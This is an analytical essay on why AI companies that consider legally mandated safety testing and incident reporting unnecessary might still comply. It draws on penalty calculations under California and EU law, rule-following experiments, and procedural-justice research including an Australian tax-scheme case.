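# Compliance with Mandatory Safety Rules by Those Who Think Them Unnecessary

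## Obeying a safety rule one thinks is unnecessary

Mandatory safety rules oblige people and companies to take precautions, such as testing a product before sale, reporting accidents or limiting a driver's hours at the wheel. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, identified two explanations that dominate the debate over why people obey such rules. Economists tend to stress sanctions, arguing that people obey when they would lose more than they gain by breaking the rule. Other social scientists stress legitimacy, the belief that an authority, or a particular law, has a right to obedience. People also often obey because they agree with the rule. A driver who thinks that tired drivers crash will rest without much prompting, but one who thinks the limit on hours is nonsense needs some other reason to stop.

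Companies that build artificial intelligence can be in the second driver's position. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual turnover is about to release a new model. The law requires it to check the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Its managers think both duties are pointless because they consider the catastrophes far-fetched and expect nobody to read the reports. Such a company is a dissenting actor, meaning a person or organisation that must follow a rule but believes the measure it requires is unnecessary.

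By late 2026, several laws could require a company to follow safety rules it thinks unnecessary. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework (a document describing how they assess and limit severe risks), follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, groups New York's legislation with California's and Illinois's as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

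### Rivalry and disbelief

A company may skip a safety test that it accepts works because a competitor is about to ship first. It may also skip the test with no competitor in sight, because it sees no danger to guard against. The two cases look alike from outside the company. Most formal work on AI safety races concerns the first case, rivalry.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a well-known model in which players race towards a large prize. Careful players take precautions, which lower their payoff, and move at speed 1. Careless players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is near, everyone does better if all are careful, provided the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. Yet players who copy whatever succeeds settle on carefulness only if that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5,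 the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. If the chance of a setback is between them, carelessness spreads even though universal caution would be best and nobody in the model doubts the danger.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as rival technology companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 0.2 after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a winner who had a setback lost all earnings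 from the task.

The researchers had expected players to behave more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. The rival's last move predicted Unsafe choices, while a player's general appetite for risk did not. In the fullest model, when the race was level and the player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, though this was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. All these patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the planned tests had failed, so they deserve some caution.

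The experiment shows the effects of rivalry well but shows almost nothing about disbelief, since the instructions told players how large the risk was. It also cannot show how much corner-cutting would remain without a rival, because every participant had one. Quite a lot might remain, since Unsafe earned 1.4 units more than Safe in each round whatever the other player did, and a person playing alone would also have noticed that difference.

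The two problems also need different remedies. If a rule binds all competitors and inspectors enforce it, a company that cut corners only out of fear of losing no longer has a reason to. A company that thinks the rule is unnecessary still sees compliance as a useless expense. Most real developers feel both pressures, but the motives that could lead a doubter to comply are easier to see in a non-strategic setting, where the actor's best choice does not depend on what rivals or peers do. A monopolist, a government laboratory or a firm with a comfortable lead comes close to this.

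The most familiar rule of thumb about compliance is much less informative in this setting. People attribute it to Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls in the 1940s. By this estimate, 20% of those under a rule obey automatically, 5% try to evade it, and the other 75% obey as long as they think the authorities will catch the 5%. *Building Better Compliance*, a response article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces the figures to Bowles's impressions of wartime petrol rationing in Connecticut. He had no systematic data, and he was describing motorists, not firms. His 75% wanted to be honest but hated to feel like suckers, so their obedience depended on what other people were getting away with. If there are no other people to consider, that motive disappears, leaving only the outlook of the 20%, whom Bowles trusted to obey "regardless of what others do".

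### Why a signal about other people does not help

McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argued that a law can change behaviour simply by changing what people expect others to do, so people might comply without facing a penalty or agreeing with the rule. The clearest case is a new society whose drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use. The state announces "drive on the right". Even with no police, each driver now expects the others to keep right, and so keeps right too to avoid a collision.

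The mechanism depends on the payoffs. McAdams illustrated it with two shoppers who lose each other in a department store with three possible meeting places. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both go to the same place and 0 if they do not. All three places are equally good, so each shopper's best choice is wherever they expect the other to go. Anything that makes one place stand out will lead both to expect the other there. McAdams extended the argument to disputes, where the parties want different things but both want to avoid some worst outcome, such as a fight.

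In the same table, testing costs the dissenting developer the same amount whether or not other companies test, and the developer thinks the benefit is zero either way. Even if it believes an announcement that everyone else will test, its best choice does not change.

McAdams and Nadler found some evidence for this limit. In one experiment, they described a property dispute to participants and held sanctions and legitimacy constant. A mandatory legal rule influenced compliance only when the dispute contained an element of coordination, as the theory predicts. However, participants only stated what they would be willing to do, which is weaker evidence than actual conduct.

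There are small exceptions. A developer that thinks incident reports are unnecessary may still use the standard reporting form, because a shared format saves everyone trouble. Besides coordinating people, law can also work without force by informing them. Nadler (2017), reviewing McAdams's later book, noted that McAdams also thinks people can learn about the world from a rule, including how dangerous an activity is. This depends on the rule changing people's beliefs, and someone who thinks the rule unnecessary may or may not be persuaded.

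### A decision rule

Suppose that a safety measure costs the actor an amount c. Let p be the actor's own estimate of the chance of harm if it skips the measure, and H the loss that the harm would cause it. Let q be the chance that the authorities penalise it for skipping, and F the size of the penalty. Finally, put every other motive for complying, from respect for law to fear of embarrassment, into one sum of money, M. The actor complies if

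c ≤ pH + qF + M

The product qF is the expected penalty. No manager puts a dollar value on respect for the law, so M is a bookkeeping device, but it shows how strong motives other than the penalty must be for a manager to comply.

The estimate p is the actor's own, not the regulator's. H covers only the actor's own loss. A disaster that falls mostly on strangers counts towards H through lawsuits and lost customers, while any concern for the strangers themselves belongs in M. For a dissenting actor, p is close to zero, so the product of p and H stays small even when H is large. For example, a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10,000. The condition is then approximately c ≤ qF + M.

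Suppose a test costs $5 million. In California, the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, makes the amount depend on severity, and allows only the Attorney General to sue. A developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework, which includes skipping a test it promised there. If the chance of a penalty is one half, a generous assumption, the expected penalty is $0.5 million and M must supply the other $4.5 million. Even with perfect detection (q = 1), M must supply $4 million. The cap applies to each violation separately, so a company that broke many duties at once would face more. At q = 0.5, it would take ten violations, each penalized at the maximum, for the expected penalty to match the cost of the test.

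The calculation is different for the same company in Europe. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million. At a 5% chance of that fine, the expected penalty is $15 million, three times the cost of the test, so the test would be worth running even if M were zero. With M at zero, the company would break even if the chance of the fine were one in sixty.

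For a developer with turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is the flat €15 million, because the Act applies whichever amount is higher. At q = 0.05, that comes to €750,000, so a small dissenter in Europe is closer to the Californian position than to that of its large European competitor. The values of q are invented, and regulators may never impose the maximum fines, but the contrast between the two laws is large enough to survive some error. The fine alone could be enough to make a large developer run the test under the European law, whereas compliance under the Californian law depends almost entirely on M.

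M can also be negative. A founder who has told the press that a rule is absurd may enjoy defying it, or may fear looking weak after giving in. In the European example, the large company would still comply as long as M was no lower than minus $10 million.

### Kinds of dissenter

Companies that face the same penalties can still behave differently. In the late 1970s Robert Kagan and John Scholz interviewed American regulators and the businesses they regulated, and officials described three large oil refineries in the same part of California. Inspectors visited each refinery almost every day, but violation rates differed sharply, and the refineries' dealings with the agency ranged from cooperation to resistance. Since q and F were roughly equal, the difference must come from c, p or M, or from how well each company was run.

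Kagan and Scholz found that people described lawbreaking firms in three ways. The amoral calculator breaks a rule when doing so is profitable, so its M is about zero. The political citizen is ordinarily inclined to obey but refuses rules it considers unreasonable, so its M is large for most laws but falls sharply for those few. The incompetent organisation means to comply but fails through ignorance or bad management, so a model of firms weighing consequences does not describe it well. These descriptions suggest deterring the calculator, negotiating with the citizen and educating the incompetent organisation. Kagan and Scholz warned that the wrong response backfires. Some criminologists distrusted the whole approach because they saw the more sympathetic descriptions as an excuse for treating corporate lawbreaking more leniently than other kinds.

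An AI developer that disagrees with a safety rule sounds like a political citizen, objecting on principle, and will certainly describe itself that way. But Kagan and Scholz noticed that business people sometimes break a rule for money and then persuade themselves that it was unreasonable. A company's claim that a rule is unnecessary is therefore poor evidence of its motive. Its response to a rule that costs almost nothing to follow is probably better evidence, because a principled objector should still object, whereas a company that cares only about money would comply.

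Valerie Braithwaite, who studies taxpayers and regulation, sorted people by their stance towards an authority, which she calls a motivational posture. *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities* lists five: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. Committed taxpayers accept the purpose of the system. Those who capitulate go along without enthusiasm, and those who resist have a grievance and show it. The disengaged have stopped caring what the authority thinks, while game players look for ways around the law. An actor that thinks a safety rule unnecessary is unlikely to be committed to it, but could adopt any of the other four postures. Capitulation is of particular interest to a regulator because the actor complies while still thinking the rule useless.

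Postures are less fixed than Kagan and Scholz's types may suggest. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, found that small business taxpayers in New Zealand could hold more than one posture at once, cooperating on some occasions and defying on others. Similarly, an AI company might file its incident reports without complaint but fight over its model tests.

Treating a company as having one belief is also a simplification. Rubin (2005), in *Images of Organizations and Consequences of Regulation*, cautioned that intuitions about how individuals respond to law are much less useful for firms, whose hierarchies and internal conflicts shape the response. The chief executive may think a test worthless while the engineers who run it disagree. Several safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could say, "That's the law."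 In a firm divided this way, a mandate gives more influence to the employees who already agree with it, and the firm may comply without its executives changing their minds.

### "There is no risk" and "this is the wrong rule"

People may object to a safety rule because they doubt the danger or because they find fault with the rule itself. The technology investor Marc Andreessen denied the danger in a 2023 essay, calling the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a superstitious handwave". Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, criticized the rules in July 2025, when the company refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. He complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", objections that someone who believes AI is dangerous could share.

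Complaints that a safety rule is badly drafted are sometimes right. In 1978 a US court struck down a federal rule that required new braking systems on lorries, because of evidence that the systems were unreliable and might have caused accidents. The manufacturers who fought the rule could do so and still accept that lorry crashes were a real danger.

The decision rule can account for this distinction if pH is multiplied by the share of the risk that the measure removes. For someone like Andreessen, p is zero. For the critic of a badly drawn rule, p may be high but the share is zero. The product is zero in both cases, so any reason to comply has to come from penalties and M. Evidence of danger might persuade the person who denies the risk, but it would not sway the critic, who wants a better measure and may already be using one voluntarily. Companies also have reason to criticize a rule's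 drafting in public rather than deny the risk, because that sounds more responsible, so some who make this complaint may not believe in the risk either.

### Compliance in form and in substance

Compliance is seldom a yes-or-no matter for an actor who disagrees with a rule. Formal compliance means doing what the rule's text requires, while substantive compliance means doing it in a way that serves the rule's purpose. A developer complies formally if it runs some test and publishes a document about it. It also complies substantively if the test could have found a dangerous capability and a bad result would have changed the release. *Building Better Compliance* notes that rote compliance can follow the letter of a law but miss its spirit, leaving the original problem only partly solved.

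The distinction matters here because complying only in form is usually cheaper. Suppose the real test costs $5 million and a hollow one, with a tidy report, costs $0.4 million. In California the expected penalty for doing nothing was $0.5 million, so a company with no other motive will run only the hollow test. Europe's larger fines do not necessarily solve this. Suppose the chance of a penalty is 5% for a missing test but only 1% for a hollow one, since an inspector must know a good deal to tell a hollow test from a real one. Doing nothing then costs the large company an expected $15 million, the hollow test $3.4 million including the expected fine, and the real test $5 million. The company picks the hollow test unless M adds at least $1.6 million in favour of the real one.

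## Following a rule because it is a rule

A driver who waits at a red light on an empty road can see that nobody is coming. Safety gives her no reason to wait, and neither does fear of a fine if there is no camera. If she waits simply because the law requires it, she is acting on a content-independent reason, which is a reason to obey a rule because it is a rule, whatever it says. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer observed in *The Questions of Authority* that in law it often matters that a person or institution has said something, rather than what they said.

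For someone who thinks a rule is unnecessary, the motive of following it because it is a rule is an obvious candidate for a large part of M, the decision rule's catch-all for other motives. A company that thinks a test is worthless might still run it simply because the statute requires it.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz developed influential versions of this idea, which *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) turned into predictions for an experiment. Hart thought that theorists had paid too much attention to the "bad man", who obeys only to avoid sanctions. He was more interested in the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires and wants to know what that is. Chess players similarly follow the rules without normally weighing the costs and benefits of an illegal move.

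Raz's account better fits a company that knows what the law requires and thinks it silly. He called the ordinary considerations for and against an act first-order reasons. For testing a model, these include the cost, the delay and the harm the test might prevent. People often weigh such reasons badly or fail to coordinate with others, and an authority can sometimes do better on their behalf. When it can, Raz argued, a legal rule works as an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to decide the matter again on first-order grounds. On this account, a law-abiding manager stops weighing the reasons for and against the test, instead of adding the rule to them as an economist would.

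Such a manager can think the rule mistaken and still obey it, because her own opinion of the test is one of the considerations that the rule excludes. But if she also denies that the legislature was entitled to decide, Raz's account gives no reason to expect her to comply.

### Obedience or coincidence

Scholars disagree about whether many people behave like this. The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* is the best-known evidence that they do. New Rambler Review's *Coercion and the Law*, a review of Schauer's book *The Force of Law*, summarises Tyler's finding that people obey even without coercive sanctions, and that morality explains their behaviour better than sanctions do. Schauer replied that obeying the law is different from acting consistently with it. Most people would refrain from murder even if no statute mentioned it, so their conduct doesn't show how much force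 the statute has. Likewise, a developer that would have tested its model for biological risks anyway is not obeying the testing law in Schauer's sense.

Self-interest creates the same difficulty, and it includes more than fear of punishment. Nadler gives the example of someone whose will is invalid because they ignored the prescribed way of making it. People who follow such formalities may look dutiful when they are only protecting their own interests. To measure the effect of law itself, researchers would have to find cases in which neither self-interest nor independent moral belief favours compliance. Schauer suspected that obedience in such cases is rarer than most people suppose, and in *Do People Obey the Law?* (2014) he agreed with another scholar's claim that people are less inclined to obey authority than conventional wisdom holds. He still thought that "because I said so", especially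 when backed by a threat of sanctions, is often a necessary way to organise people who disagree.

Critics complain that Schauer reached his conclusion partly by definition, because he excluded evidence about moral values and legitimacy. For actors who disagree with a rule, he was right to exclude moral agreement, since they have none. Excluding legitimacy seems too strict, because a company can think a test useless and still believe that the legislature is entitled to impose it. Its belief in the legislature's authority is one of the few things that might make it comply.

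### Waiting for the light to change

A company that disagrees with a safety rule is the kind of case needed to meet Schauer's challenge, but it is hard to observe one that faces no penalty and has no reputation at stake. Researchers can remove those motives in a laboratory. The economists Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had participants walk a stick figure past five traffic lights, losing money while they waited at red. In their university laboratory, 62.5% followed the rule to wait.

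Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, simplified the task and ran experiments with 14,034 participants, mostly American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth $1, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions stated that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". They also explained that participants would earn most by crossing as fast as possible and that breaking the rule carried no penalty.

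According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, participants who ran the red light typically earned about $0.85 and those who waited earned about $0.35, so obeying the rule cost about 50 cents. Participants acted alone and anonymously, their earnings did not depend on anyone else's choices, and breaking the rule hurt nobody.

About 70% waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by crossing, 58% waited. The researchers then replaced the traffic light with a cross above a grey area, in case the picture was triggering a habit from the road, and about 60% still waited. About 60% of students in a Nottingham laboratory also waited. In related studies of other groups, from Berlin teenagers to Swedish adults, between 53% and 58% waited.

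The one exception is a 2021 rerun of the task on Mechanical Turk, in which only 25% of participants followed the rule. The team discounted this result because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. That seems reasonable, although even participants who reported no experience followed the rule only 32% of the time. If the 2021 result stood alone, it would be a serious problem for the earlier ones.

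A later experiment gives more reason to trust the higher figures. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,033 Americans from a different platform in 2023 and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants steered a circle to a fork where one branch paid $1.00 and the other $0.50, and the rule was to take the lower-paying branch. This design removed the waiting, so patience could not explain the results. Compliance was between 51% and 63% in all ten versions. Before choosing, however, every participant watched seven earlier players, at least six of whom had followed the rule, so the experiment did not test people acting entirely alone.

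### How much of this is respect for the rule?

Participants who waited may have done so because they thought other people would expect it. Gächter and colleagues found that such expectations form even around an arbitrary rule. They asked a separate group to judge the task as spectators. Nearly 80% thought most people would consider following the rule very appropriate, and 90% thought most would consider breaking it at least somewhat inappropriate.

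To separate respect for the rule from these expectations, the researchers asked new participants to choose in five scenarios. In one version, the scenarios varied the share of other people who disapproved of breaking the rule, from under 20% to over 80%, and in another, the share who followed it. Participants' payment depended on their choice in the scenario that matched the real figures. Anyone who followed the rule in all five scenarios must have had a reason that did not depend on other people's views or conduct.

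About a fifth of participants followed the rule in every scenario, 19% in the version about disapproval and 20% in the version about conduct. Another 29% and 34%, respectively, broke it in every scenario. Roughly 30% followed it once enough others disapproved of violations or complied themselves, and the rest showed no steady pattern. After adding data from a later repetition of the baseline task, the researchers put the share of unconditional followers at 22% to 23%. They consider this a lower bound on respect for rules, because people whose choices depend on what others do or think may also respect rules to some degree.

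Only about a quarter of people can be relied on to do something pointless because a rule requires it, regardless of what others do or think. A slightly larger group will not do so under any of the conditions described. This breakdown matters more than the overall rate of 55–70%, which suggests that most people will comply.

Seeing actual violations had a similar effect. In another experiment, participants repeated the task while watching between one and six earlier players. With no players to watch, 77% followed the rule on this second attempt. In groups of two or more, a single violator lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. The rate fell to 55% when all six players broke the rule, but did not rise significantly when all six followed it. The violations still had some influence when participants later did the task alone again. In a study by Bicchieri and colleagues, one violator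 among seven similarly lowered compliance from 60.2% to 54.5%. It made no significant difference whether participants had been led to see the violator as a member of their own group.

McAdams's coordination mechanism cannot explain this, because waiting cost the same whatever other people did. Other people's conduct seems to have changed participants' sense of what was acceptable. In a separate test, 42% of those who had seen six violations thought most people would find breaking the rule at least somewhat appropriate. So M can depend on peers even when the rest of the decision does not. A company indifferent to its rivals' commercial strategies may still find a rule easier to ignore after watching another firm openly ignore it.

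### Adding a purpose and a penalty

A final set of experiments added other motives one at a time. In the first, breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. The second kept the donation and added a 10% chance that the computer would inspect the participant's decision and take away everything earned in the task if it found a violation. The third raised the chance of inspection to 90%. About 500 people took part in each version, and separate groups answered the questions that identify unconditional followers.

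| Version | Followed the rule | Followed it in every scenario | Expected penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 55% | 27% | none |
| Violation cancels a donation | 61% | 39% | none |
| Donation and 10% inspection | 62% | 41% | about 8.5 cents |
| Donation and 90% inspection | 78% | 57% | about 76.5 cents |

The expected penalties are calculated from a violator's usual earnings of $0.85. The compliance cost c was 50 cents, so with no inspection, M had to be at least 50 cents for a participant to wait. A 10% chance of losing 85 cents, an expected penalty of 8.5 cents, lowered that requirement to 41.5 cents. Anyone whose M was between 41.5 and 50 cents should therefore have switched from breaking the rule to following it. The rate barely changed, which suggests that few people had an M in that range. Most either had enough respect for the rule, or concern for the Red Cross,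 to wait without an inspection, or had so little that 8.5 cents made no difference.

Another possible explanation is that a weak penalty persuaded some people to wait at the light but discouraged others, who felt that accepting the penalty entitled them to jump it. The experiment gives little support to this, because the share of unconditional followers did not fall. But with groups of this size, it could have missed a real effect of five or six points in either direction.

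If companies behaved in the same way, weak enforcement would add very little to any respect for the law they already had. The 10% chance of inspection carried an expected penalty worth about 17% of the cost of obeying, compared with 10% in the Californian example. The 90% chance raised the expected penalty to about one and a half times the cost, and that did change behaviour, by 16 points. The ratio was higher still for the large company in the European example.

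Even so, 22% of participants broke the rule when doing so meant giving up a guaranteed 35 cents for an average of 8.5 cents. The researchers suggest that some were gambling and that others expected violations to be common. About 6% broke the rule in every scenario, perhaps out of defiance.

The donation raised conformity by about seven points and the share of unconditional followers by somewhat more. People seem to follow a rule more firmly when they see a point in it. A dissenting actor sees no point in the rule, so its position is closest to the version with only the rule. Nobody tested a 90% inspection without the donation, so the 78% figure may be too high for people who think breaking the rule does no harm.

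### When the actor rejects the content

Nobody in these experiments had much reason to object to the rule. Bicchieri and colleagues note that their task was morally neutral and that its rule neither supported nor contradicted anyone's moral outlook. People who wait at a meaningless light have no opinion to overcome, but executives who have argued publicly that a test is worthless may feel that complying concedes the argument.

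*Procedure–content interaction in attitudes to law*, Gur and Jackson's analysis of a 2012 survey of 1,603 Americans, suggests that this matters a good deal. Respondents reported how often in the past five years they had made an exaggerated insurance claim, bought goods that might be stolen, dumped litter illegally or taken something from a shop. They also rated how wrong each act was and how far they agreed with statements such as "all laws should be strictly obeyed". Earlier work on the same data had treated moral judgement and the sense of duty as having separate effects that add together. Gur and Jackson asked whether each also strengthens the other's effect.

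Among respondents who thought the acts most seriously wrong, those with a very weak sense of duty to obey the law had an expected count of more than 1.2 offences, while those with an average sense of duty had fewer than 0.2. Among respondents who saw least wrong in the acts, sense of duty made little difference. A general belief in obeying the law was therefore least useful for predicting conduct where people saw little wrong in breaking the particular law.

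This weakens the hope that respect for law will make dissenting companies comply. It also complicates the decision rule, in which duty was just one part of the sum M. If Gur and Jackson are right, the size of that part depends on what the actor thinks of the safety rule. Kagan and Scholz's political citizen behaves this way.

The survey, however, is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people reported their own offences, 82% reported none, and a correlation cannot show that duty caused anyone to behave well. It also included few real dissenters. So few people gave low ratings that Gur and Jackson combined them into one group, whose average answers ranged from about halfway between "not wrong at all" and "only a little wrong" to slightly above "only a little wrong". Shoplifting also differs from skipping a model test, because a person can think the test useless without seeing anything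 admirable in breaking the law.

A 2017 experiment by Hoeft and colleagues provides some evidence on the other side. In it, 784 people chose between option A, which paid them 60 cents, and option B, which paid them 50. One option also gave a second person 50 cents and the other gave that person 10, with a coin toss deciding which was which. Participants could check the result before choosing. Some saw a request to choose A, some saw a request to choose B, and the rest saw no request. Participants who saw a request were also reminded that they were free to ignore it.

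People who treat a request as an exclusionary reason should be less interested in looking up the answer, whatever the request is. Without a request, 32% looked, and with either request, 25% did. The drop was modest and only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. A habit of following instructions would produce the same pattern, but Raz's account does predict it. The requests also changed people's choices, including when people were asked to choose the option that paid them less.

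The participants most relevant to someone who disagrees with a rule are those who looked and found that B was worse for everybody. They knew that choosing B would cost them money and do no good. Without a request, about 97% of them chose A. When asked to choose B, about 79% still chose A, so roughly one in five followed a request that they could see was harmful. Only about a quarter of the 266 people who received the request looked, and about half of those would have learned that B was worse, so the 79% figure comes from a few dozen participants.

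That is close to the share of unconditional followers in the traffic-light task, although the match may be a coincidence. Together with the survey, it suggests that some people still respect a rule after learning that it is pointless, but that they are a minority. It would be unwise to expect most dissenters to comply for this reason, or to use the 55–70% figure to predict their compliance.

### From a participant to a company

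These findings may not apply to AI developers because the stakes were tiny, and larger stakes could make developers either more or less likely to comply. Participants who followed the rule gave up more than half of what they could have earned. A $5 million test is 0.05% of turnover for a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, so a firm might find the test easier to bear than a participant found the wait. But a few cents are easy to give up for the sake of feeling honest, and a delayed launch may cost far more than the test. People respond to price even when the stakes are very low. When Hoeft and colleagues charged one cent to look up the other person's payoff, the share who looked fell from 37% to 18%.

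A more revealing result may be that conformity fell from 70% to 58% when questions about earnings made people work out what they would gain by breaking the rule. A large company has a finance department that does this for every significant expense, and somebody will ask what the test is for. Companies are therefore likely to resemble the participants who did the calculation, and they will usually have done it more thoroughly.

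How individual respect for rules affects a company's decisions depends heavily on who can make or block them. Suppose, for illustration, that 23% of directors are unconditional rule-followers and that a board of seven is a random draw. The chance that the board includes at least one is about 84%, so the company will probably run the test if any director can insist on it. The chance that they form a majority is only about 5%, so the company probably will not run the test if a majority must want it for its own sake. If one founder controls the decision, the chance that the founder is an unconditional rule-follower is 23%. Real directors are not random draws, and people who have built a company around a contested technology may be less deferential than most.

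The people in a firm who follow a safety rule because it is a rule may be its lawyers and compliance officers rather than its board members. A company lawyer's job is to establish what the statute requires, and usually not to judge whether the requirement is wise. Compliance officers also tend to treat a legal duty as settled, partly because of their training and partly because they may have to sign the documents. Hart thought that a legal system could exist as long as its officials accepted the rules to some degree, even if ordinary citizens did not. Similarly, a firm could comply with a rule its executives think foolish if its lawyers and compliance staff accept the rule and the executives leave the matter to them.

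Respect for the law will not automatically lead a firm to follow a safety rule its executives think unnecessary. The executives would have to accept that the legislature was entitled to impose the rule even though they disagree with it, since Raz's account does not apply to someone who rejects both the rule and the legislature's authority. People in the firm would also have to expect colleagues and other companies to take the rule seriously, because far more study participants followed a rule when they expected this of others than when hardly anyone else followed it. And the lawyer or compliance officer who accepts the rule would need the power to stop a release, or at least to make it uncomfortable to overrule them. Their respect for the law will do little to secure compliance if the chief executive can dismiss them and nobody outside the firm will find out.

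The burden of complying would also have to stay modest. In the experiments, a minority paid 50 cents to follow a pointless rule, but the experiments did not measure how much more those people would have paid. A developer who thinks a rule unnecessary is more likely to file a two-page incident report out of respect for the law than to postpone a major release for three months. None of these studies identified people who thought a rule unnecessary and then increased the burden of following it until they stopped. That experiment would come closest to settling the question.

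## Fair treatment by the regulator

A regulator can do little about how much executives already respect rules, but it controls how its officials treat those executives. Tom Tyler, whose evidence on obedience Schauer disputed, argued that this treatment matters a great deal because it shapes whether people think an authority has a right to their obedience. Psychologists use the term "procedural justice" for fair treatment by an authority, which means hearing people out, respecting them and dealing with them neutrally.

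On Tyler's account, people see an authority as more legitimate when it treats them through a fair procedure. They then feel more obliged to follow its decisions and are more likely to comply, even if they disagree with the rule or dislike the outcome. A developer that thinks a test is worthless might therefore still run it if the agency has treated the developer fairly.

Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, list six things that, according to Tyler, people look for in fair treatment. Suppose an agency orders a developer to repeat a test. The developer will want to know whether the agency heard the developer's side, whether other developers face the same demand, and whether officials decided on the facts or out of prejudice. It will also want to know whether the agency had accurate information,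 whether mistakes can be corrected, and whether officials treated it with respect.

Tyler thought that fair treatment also signals to people that they are valued members of a group, which makes them more willing to do what the group expects. Social identity could therefore affect compliance separately from legitimacy. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson, whose abstract appears in the American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015), pointed out that few studies had compared the influence of the two.

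### The authority and the law

The law professors Bowers and Robinson describe two separate lines of research on criminal justice. In the first, researchers argue that fair enforcement gives a system legitimacy. In the second, they argue that a system gains moral credibility when its punishments match people's intuitions about justice. Safety regulation allows a similar distinction. A company can trust the European Commission to apply the AI Act even-handedly and still think one of the Act's duties useless, while another might accept the duty but think the officials incompetent.

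Fair procedure mainly improves people's opinion of the authority, but dissenters object to the rule itself. Tyler's theory can apply to them only if their goodwill towards the authority makes up for their low opinion of the rule.

### A tax bill that most people refused to pay

In the 1990s about 42,000 Australians put money into mass-marketed schemes that offered large tax deductions. One of these schemes, Oracle, involved investing in a business that ran personal development workshops. An investor put in A$10,000, borrowed A$30,000 from the promoter's finance company and claimed a deduction of A$40,000. The tax refund could reach A$19,400, which left the investor A$9,400 ahead. If the business made no profit, the investor did not have to repay the loan.

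In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office concluded that people had joined such schemes mainly to avoid tax. It cancelled deductions that investors had claimed up to six years earlier and demanded immediate repayment, with interest and penalties. Three and a half years later, more than half of the investors had still not agreed to pay.

Murphy (2004), in *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, interviewed 29 people in and around the mining town of Kalgoorlie who had invested in tax schemes. Twenty-five said they had checked their scheme with an independent adviser, such as an accountant or solicitor, so they believed they had obeyed the law. Much of their anger was about how the Tax Office had treated them. They found its letters baffling and threatening, and some had received them just before Christmas. Many thought the letters accused them of being tax cheats, although the Tax Office had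 not used those words.

They also resented the delay. The Tax Office had begun investigating such schemes as early as 1987, but it said nothing for years and kept paying refunds, which investors took as approval. It then charged interest from the date of each original claim. One woman expected a bill of about A$10,000 and received one for A$40,000, much of it interest and penalties. Another investor's M in the decision rule had become negative: he had started asking tradesmen for a cash price so that the Tax Office would lose revenue elsewhere.

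Murphy and Byng (2002), in *Preliminary findings from 'The Australian Tax System Survey of Tax Scheme Investors'*, found similar feelings in a national sample. They posted questionnaires to 6,000 investors and received 2,301 replies (a response rate of 43%), of which they analysed 2,292. About 85% thought the demand to amend their tax returns was unreasonable, and 90% said they trusted the Tax Office less. Ninety per cent considered the Tax Office "a lot" or "completely" to blame for their situation, but only 8% blamed themselves that much.

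It is hard to tell from these answers whether unfair treatment caused the refusals. Anyone facing an unexpected A$40,000 bill has reason to think badly of whoever sent it. Murphy began her search for interviewees with people who were especially vocal in the community, and angry investors may have been more likely to return the questionnaire. The Oracle figures also make it hard to believe that every investor was an innocent victim. Some investors may have decided the rule was at fault only after the bill arrived, like some of Kagan and Scholz's business people. Murphy herself advised caution about causal conclusions.

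In February 2002 the Tax Office offered to drop the interest and penalties for investors who had been victims of aggressive marketing and bad advice. It gave them two years to repay the tax without further interest and explained the terms clearly. By 21 June, 87% had accepted, though accepting the terms did not mean they had paid. Murphy attributed the success to the Tax Office's willingness to give investors the benefit of the doubt and stop treating them as cheats.

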